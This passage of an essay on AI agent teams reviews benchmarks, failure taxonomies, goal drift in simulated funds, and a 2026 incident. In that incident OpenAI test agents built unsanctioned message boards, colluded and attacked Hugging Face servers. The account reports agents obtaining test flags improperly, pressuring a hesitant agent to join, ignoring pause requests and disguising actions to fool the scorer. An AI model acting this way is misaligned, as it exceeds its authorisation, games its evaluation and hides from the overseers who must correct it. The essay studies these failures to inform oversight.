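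This fits Ashby's point that dividing a problem saves a designer effort only if the parts are independent. Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and gave financial analysis and planning almost the same score, 0.41 and 0.42. They conclude that whether a task can be divided matters more than how complex it is. The scores support this only weakly, because Kim and colleagues based them partly on how teams had performed.

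Teams also took more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent, which averaged 7.2. Independent agents needed 58 per cent more, decentralised teams 263 per cent, centralised teams 285 per cent and hybrid teams 515 per cent. With a fixed budget, more turns leave less reasoning for each turn.

Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, *T*, to the number of agents, *n*:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

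By this formula, doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3, close to the fourfold increase expected if the extra work came from pairs of agents. The earlier calculation, in which trouble between pairs limited a principal to 358 delegates, made the same assumption. But the formula comes from averages over small teams, so it is at best a rough guide to large ones. The paper also states that agents have too little capacity left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four, but in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

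### Two measures of error

The most quoted numbers from this study are error factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. They cannot mean that these teams fail 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent fails on about half of the tasks.

These factors are trace-level estimates, based on the tokens in each run's records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1. The factor was 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid ones. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply 1.18 for independent agents and only 1.01 for centralised teams.

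The effect of using a team again varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The success rates in the table imply that a centralised team fails 0.57 times as often as a single agent on financial analysis, while independent agents fail 1.92 times as often as a single agent on planning.

It is unclear exactly what the trace-level factor measures. Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures among independent agents, because these agents never exchange messages, yet independent agents have the highest factor. The factor presumably includes duplicated work and uncorrected mistakes. Kim and colleagues also use a single value for each kind of team across all six benchmarks, so the factor cannot show that coordination was worse on one task than on another.

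Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent agents, probably because the coordinator could see everyone's results. But hybrid teams had coordination failures, such as misread messages, in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams. Review by a coordinator seems to help, as expected from the theoretical bound on errors with and without a checking hub, but adding more communication channels on top of it seems to create new faults.

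### How firm the 45 per cent threshold is

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is partly because an agent that already succeeds 90 per cent of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The 45 per cent figure comes from an equation fitted to the results. In it, the number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and the product of the number of agents and the single agent's success rate has a coefficient of −0.236. The two effects cancel at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average success rate, which is about 45 per cent. But the first coefficient has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie from about 0.3 standard deviations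 below the average to 0.7 above it.

Results on the same benchmark also resemble one another, so 260 configurations contain less information than 260 unrelated results would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the coefficient of −0.236 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate remained significant by itself, but that mostly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

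The threshold has better support from a direct test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each result rests on only 20 tasks, so it is uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way. Office work is an exception to the threshold, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

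The full equation accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full equation is better at ranking the five options than at predicting their results, and it picked the best option for 87 per cent of the configurations held back to test it.

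They also reported that coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, but this effect is no longer significant after the same correction (p = 0.205), and decentralised teams did well on Workbench, which has the most tools. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* gives a cybernetic reason to expect something like this effect, since an agent with a very large repertoire has to use some of its capacity to choose from it.

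*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design and not as a universal principle, which seems right. A principal might use the threshold to decide whether to test a team at all, but should not take it as a limit on what delegation can do.

### How agent teams go wrong

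Success rates do not show where a team broke down. The best-known attempt to find out is the 2025 paper "Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?" by Mert Cemri and colleagues. Their classification sorts 1,642 records of runs, from seven software frameworks for agent teams, into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains that these faults fall into three groups. Faults in system design include agents ignoring their instructions and teams having no rule for when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes conversations restarting and losing their earlier content, and agents disregarding what others have told them. Faults in verification are missing, incomplete or incorrect checks. In the terms of the earlier sections, faults can start in the principal's instructions, between its delegates, or in the checks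 on their work.

Checks seem especially important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a failed run must contain a mistake that no check corrected. Repeated steps were a much poorer warning sign, appearing in 71 per cent of Gemini's failed runs and 59 per cent of its successful ones, so a supervisor that watched for them would mostly raise false alarms.

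*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, so the chain produced a confident number with little evidence to support it. Adding reviewers would have helped in that case. In another case, reviewing did harm, because agents who criticised one another's estimates persuaded a minority to give up the right answer.

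*MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. A principal that counted only the problems its subagents reported would therefore underestimate the residual variety. The paper also found that language models acting as judges disagree about the detailed cause of these failures, so detailed percentages in any classification that relies on such judges call for caution.

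The broad kinds of failure are at least few and easy to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six main categories, 11 subcategories and 26 specific faults. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the categories and subcategories and about 81 per cent of the specific faults. Finding nearly all of the faults took 2,000 runs. Among the rarest were flattery and refusing to change one's mind. A principal could prepare for most of this trouble with a few general remedies, as Ashby's mechanics did for air-conditioners, but the rare faults would keep surprising it. (None of these figures covers faults that did not occur in the 3,211 runs.)

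When each agent keeps its own private records, as agents from separate organisations would, the team has no shared conversation to lose. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists problems that arise instead, such as an agent failing to discover that another has a needed ability, or delegating work and never using the result.

### Spending more tokens on a problem

An equal budget is a strict test, since delegates are attractive largely because they can do extra work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that uses them for this purpose. A lead agent plans how to answer a question, creates subagents to search for different parts of the answer at the same time, and combines what they find.

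In Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

The team also used more computing. Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its teams about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. Its comparison therefore does not show that a team would beat a single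 agent using the same number of tokens.

However, this is roughly what amplification means for a principal at its limit. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent working alone has to read everything itself. Subagents each read separately and send back a summary, so the lead agent can draw on far more text than it could read. In Beer's terms, subagents amplify the lead agent's questions and attenuate the results from the web. Running subagents in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

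Anthropic had to make many adjustments before the subagents worked well together. Early versions of the system created 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and the subagents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead agent also needed rules for how many subagents to use for different questions.

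When Anthropic published the account, the lead agent still could not redirect subagents while they worked, and it had to wait for a whole group to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams because it has fewer parts that agents can do separately. *CooperBench* (2026) later found that cooperating coding agents did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together do worse than one alone.

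### A shared store of work

In these teams, agents send their results to a coordinator or to one another, so at least one recipient has more to read whenever the team grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system designed to remove this burden. No agent in ScaleMAS has a role, gives orders or sends messages to a particular agent. Agents publish finished work in a shared store and look there for work they can use.

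Each entry describes a subtask, its result and the earlier entries or sources it relies on. For example, one agent might publish a likely answer to a question with the background it has gathered, then check one of the clues and publish the result, citing its first entry. Another agent searching for that clue could find the second entry, follow its citation to the first and publish a conclusion based on both, without either agent having to wait for the other.

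A search returns a fixed number of entries, however many the store contains. The system ranks them by how well they match the search and how often later entries have cited them. Each entry's citation weight starts at zero, and each citation moves it a set fraction of the way towards one. If the fraction were a half, two citations in quick succession would raise the weight to about three-quarters. Weights also shrink steadily over time, so an entry that is no longer cited falls in the ranking.

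Performance rose as the teams grew. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, going from one agent to 16 raised success on BrowseComp-Plus from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent, and on a set of mathematical proofs from 24 to 56 per cent. On software faults, the gains stopped after eight agents. Two tests went up to 128 agents. In one, a search for contradictions planted in software manuals, the score rose with every doubling of the team and reached 50.9 per cent. In the other, the proofs, most of the gain came by 16 agents, and the score levelled off just below 60 per cent.

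In a rival method, every agent reads what all the others produce. Increasing the number of agents from two to 16 on BrowseComp-Plus raised its token use per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent. Eight ScaleMAS agents reached 60 per cent with about 20 million tokens. They also avoided some duplicated work. With Qwen3.5-9B on that benchmark, eight agents took only about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one.

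Running more agents would probably help a little even without any sharing, so Qi and colleagues tested four agents in three conditions.

| Benchmark | No store | Private store for each agent | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 38.0% | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Mathematical proofs | 36.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Contradictions in manuals | 8.1% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

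On BrowseComp-Plus, about half the gain came from giving each agent a place to keep notes, and the rest from letting the agents read one another's notes. Without ranking by citation, eight agents scored 40.8 per cent instead of 60.

These results bear on the objection that trouble can arise between any two delegates. If every agent reads every other agent's work, total reading grows with the number of pairs. If agents instead search that work, and each search returns a fixed number of entries, total reading grows only with the number of agents and how often they search. A principal could then run far more delegates before coordination used up the gain from delegation, as long as the searches kept finding the right entries.

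The store also worked well when agents stopped working. Adding an agent that failed at every step to a team of seven healthy ones left the score unchanged at 19.4 per cent. By contrast, a system that sent everything through one coordinator lost more than half its score when each agent was absent for a fifth of the steps. But a broken agent publishes nothing, so this kind of failure is easy to tolerate. An agent that published plausible mistakes could do much more harm, particularly if other agents cited them and so raised their ranking. A store that helps agents build on one another's work might also help them collaborate on work nobody wants, as agents did in some of the incidents of 2026.

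Qi and colleagues created the test with contradictions themselves. They designed it to reward combining information from several agents, and it does not penalise false reports. They did not compare their teams with a single agent given as many tokens as the whole team. The study is good evidence that a shared store makes better use of many agents than group messaging does, but it does not show how much a single agent could achieve with a much larger token budget.

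### The port of Bun

In July 2026, one engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. A port is a rewrite that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Porting differs from most programming in what the agents can check, which may explain why this project seems to contradict the poor results for teams of coding agents.

When a team writes a new program, two agents may make different decisions about what it should do. In a port, the old program's behavior already determines this. Because Bun runs JavaScript, a test written in JavaScript can run unchanged on both the old and new versions. Where no test exists, an agent can give both versions the same input and compare the results. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects many pieces that do not fit together.

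Checks like these compare each piece of work with the original goal, so they can stop control loss from building up. They also determine how much reaches the person in charge. One engineer could not closely follow everything that 50 workflows write, but might be able to handle the tests that keep failing. Without the checks, the workflows could easily produce more disagreements than one person could settle.

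The port is a single success with no comparison group. It does not show that 50 workflows did better than five would have, or how many faults the tests missed. But it suggests that coding suits delegation much better when a reliable check already exists.

### What stronger models change

Delegation has helped most on tasks that divide into parts, contain more material than one agent can handle, and produce results that are easy to check or combine. It has helped least when each step depends on the one before. Stronger models may change which tasks belong in each group.

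On a fixed set of tasks, a better model usually leaves less for a team to add. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, all with the same score for general ability:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

The best teams all performed at about the same level, so the model that did best alone gained least. This fits the idea of a threshold, though three models on one benchmark do not prove it. In the same test, the fitted equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for each model, and it was wrong for all three.

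A better model seems to gain less from delegating work it can already do alone, but it may gain more from delegating work that is too large for one agent. Qi and colleagues gave Claude 5 Sonnet, the more capable model, a version of the contradiction test with twice as much text to search as Qwen3.5-9B had. Going from one agent to eight raised Claude's score by about 47 points, from 10.6 to 57.5 per cent. Qwen's score on the easier version rose by about 19 points, from 4.1 to 23.1 per cent.

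Greater ability does not guarantee cooperation, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while its weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. The researchers automated one side of the communication to tell whether a model was unable to cooperate or failed to share what it had. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Clear procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that had been unable to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information. Subagents given the same instructions may therefore not act on a shared goal.

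Cemri and colleagues also doubted that better models would be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. The gains from ScaleMAS support this view, because the same models did much better when only their way of sharing work changed.

A team's performance may also depend on whether its strongest models are coordinators or workers. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company in centralised teams, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. This was true for all three companies, but the differences were only two to five percentage points. If the pattern holds more widely, a superintelligence could not make up for weak subagents just by directing them well. It would need highly capable subagents,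 which would also have more ways to cause trouble.

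## Drift and unrequested behaviour among large numbers of AI agents

Tests of agent teams mostly measure whether a team finishes its task. They reveal less about what agents might do unasked, because the tasks are short and offer few temptations. Researchers have measured drift in longer simulations. The best evidence about agents taking up joint projects of their own comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

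### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having language models run a simulated investment fund. The instructions give the model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At each simulated quarter, the model receives new prices and buys or sells shares. Some shares suit its goal and the rest suit a competing one, such as profit, so its trades show which goal it is following.

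In one test, the agent received news that rival funds were doing better and emails from stakeholders who wanted a different policy, but nobody explicitly told it to change its goal. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four drifted over 30 steps. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue its assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

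Some of the drift under the plain instructions may have been reasonable judgement. A fund manager whose investors ask for lower emissions has some reason to listen, and a principal might want delegates that do. The firmer instructions left no room for that judgement, so the drift that remained is better evidence of a fault.

A harder test required the agent to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then notice when to switch back. Firm instructions were not enough to prevent drift in this test. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no measured drift in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. A principal that reviewed only its subagents' new decisions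 would miss much of this drift.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, which mostly led to much less drift. They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

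### Drift that passes to a successor

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B over 30 steps of the same simulation. All five showed zero drift apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before.

The results changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and could see the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they act usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

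In a longer version with a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept their old investments.

An agent's own record can have the same effect. When the experimenters reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old one. A simpler test of obedience, which measured how well models followed their original instructions when a later message contradicted them, did not predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B was third best on that test, yet it readily inherited drift.

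These experiments are small. Each trading test had ten runs, and the simplest takeover test used the record of a single GPT-4o mini run. A similar experiment on ranking emergency room patients suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Even so, inherited drift would make it less effective to replace a drifted subagent with a new one. Suppose that a subagent inheriting a clean record starts to drift in 1 per cent of shifts, and that one inheriting a drifted record recovers with probability *r*. In the long run, the share of shifts spent drifting is 0.01/(0.01 + *r*), which is about 2 per cent if half of the successors recover and 17 per cent if one in twenty does. If none recovers, drift eventually affects every shift. Giving each successor only the goal and the current state of the work would avoid this, though, as usual, it would lose what earlier subagents had learned.

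### The attack on Hugging Face

In the simulations, the experimenters supplied the pressure to drift. In July 2026, a large number of agents supplied it to one another.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them found that they could leave messages for others in a shared system.

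The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. It took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company redact non-public information.

An agent with an apparently impossible task posted the first request for help on the main message board late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of some of its servers and access to a limited amount of private data.

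An agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator, though nobody had appointed one. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of them to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto an action, but these rules worked unevenly. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. In another, a group of agents ignored requests to pause and kept blocking someone else's work. METR nevertheless believes the agents achieved things together that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have achieved alone. Delegation seems to have amplified what the agents could do, but for a purpose their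 principal had not chosen.

### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In Beer's scheme, a unit should refer a problem it can't solve to the level above. These agents rarely gave up, so they took their problems to other agents instead.

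Many agents already had a flag they had obtained improperly. They inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online.

The two motives were hard to separate. METR had AI agents classify the reasons expressed by 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail, so they are only moderate evidence for its conclusion.

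The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and many relied on the same paper. They were therefore unlikely to correct one another, and a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake.

In most of this behaviour, the agents were still trying to pass their tests, though by forbidden means, so it was not drift in the sense of the trading simulation. But some agents abandoned their own tasks. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results might help the other agents.

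### Links that nobody planned

As Bostrom's argument from copies predicts, these nearly identical agents cooperated well. METR saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. But cooperating with one another did not make the agents loyal to OpenAI.

Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. One agent paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Others refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

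OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. OpenAI's technical report on the incident suggests that the models generalised from this to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded them for using those channels. For any principal that wants teams, training that makes subagents better at finding and helping each other may also make them more likely to form connections that the principal did not intend.

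Separating delegates should reduce problems between pairs of them, and OpenAI had planned for the agents not to interact at all. Once about 1,200 agents shared a board, some 719,000 pairs could affect each other without separate conversations, because any agent could read what the others had posted.

The links between the agents also increased the scale of the disturbance. If 700 isolated agents each try to cheat, a supervisor has many similar small problems and may be able to solve them all with one better check. When the 700 act together, they can divide the work, combine their discoveries and attack a target that none could manage alone.

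The incident only partly supports Drexler's view that collusion between AI services would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Agents had been using an earlier message board since May. OpenAI unintentionally erased it in early July while repairing the system, but a new one appeared within days. Activity did fall sharply on 12 July, after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Losing the coordinators seems to have disrupted the agents more than losing the messages, although Hugging Face also shut out the remaining agents the next day.

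### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led investigators to another board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, more than a week after the attack began.

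So some of the residual variety did reach people, but they filtered out what mattered most. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

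Auditing the agents afterwards was difficult too. METR had about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, and could not read them all, so it relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents often supervised further subagents and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and METR took some time to notice. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

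All of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their reports but was not confident that it would have detected any.

The records were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had disguised some of their actions. The disguised actions METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Still, an audit is much less useful if subagents can alter the evidence, so a principal would need records they cannot change.

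### How far the incident applies to other deployments

A well-designed hierarchy might not fail in the same way as the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Those were test agents with separate assignments, many of them impossible, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and controls could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. A superintelligence would presumably also notice sooner that a task was impossible or that its agents were talking to one another.

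The incident also does not show that large groups of agents usually form such links. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched are known to have used the main board. But the attack was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many agents were running and how many incidents went unnoticed.

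Large deployments are also limited as evidence that many agents can run without drifting. Anthropic said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. This shows that one company can operate agents on that scale, but not how often they drifted, how much human attention they needed or whether they affected one another.

Unwanted behaviour starts more often in a larger group of agents, but how far it spreads depends largely on the links between them. As an invented example, suppose one agent in 10,000 starts something unwanted on a given day, so that a group of 30,000 produces about three cases. If each agent involved recruits an average of 0.5 others, and those agents recruit at the same rate, the expected total is six. At 0.9 recruits each it is 30, and at one or more the behaviour can keep spreading until the operator stops it or there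 are no agents left to recruit.
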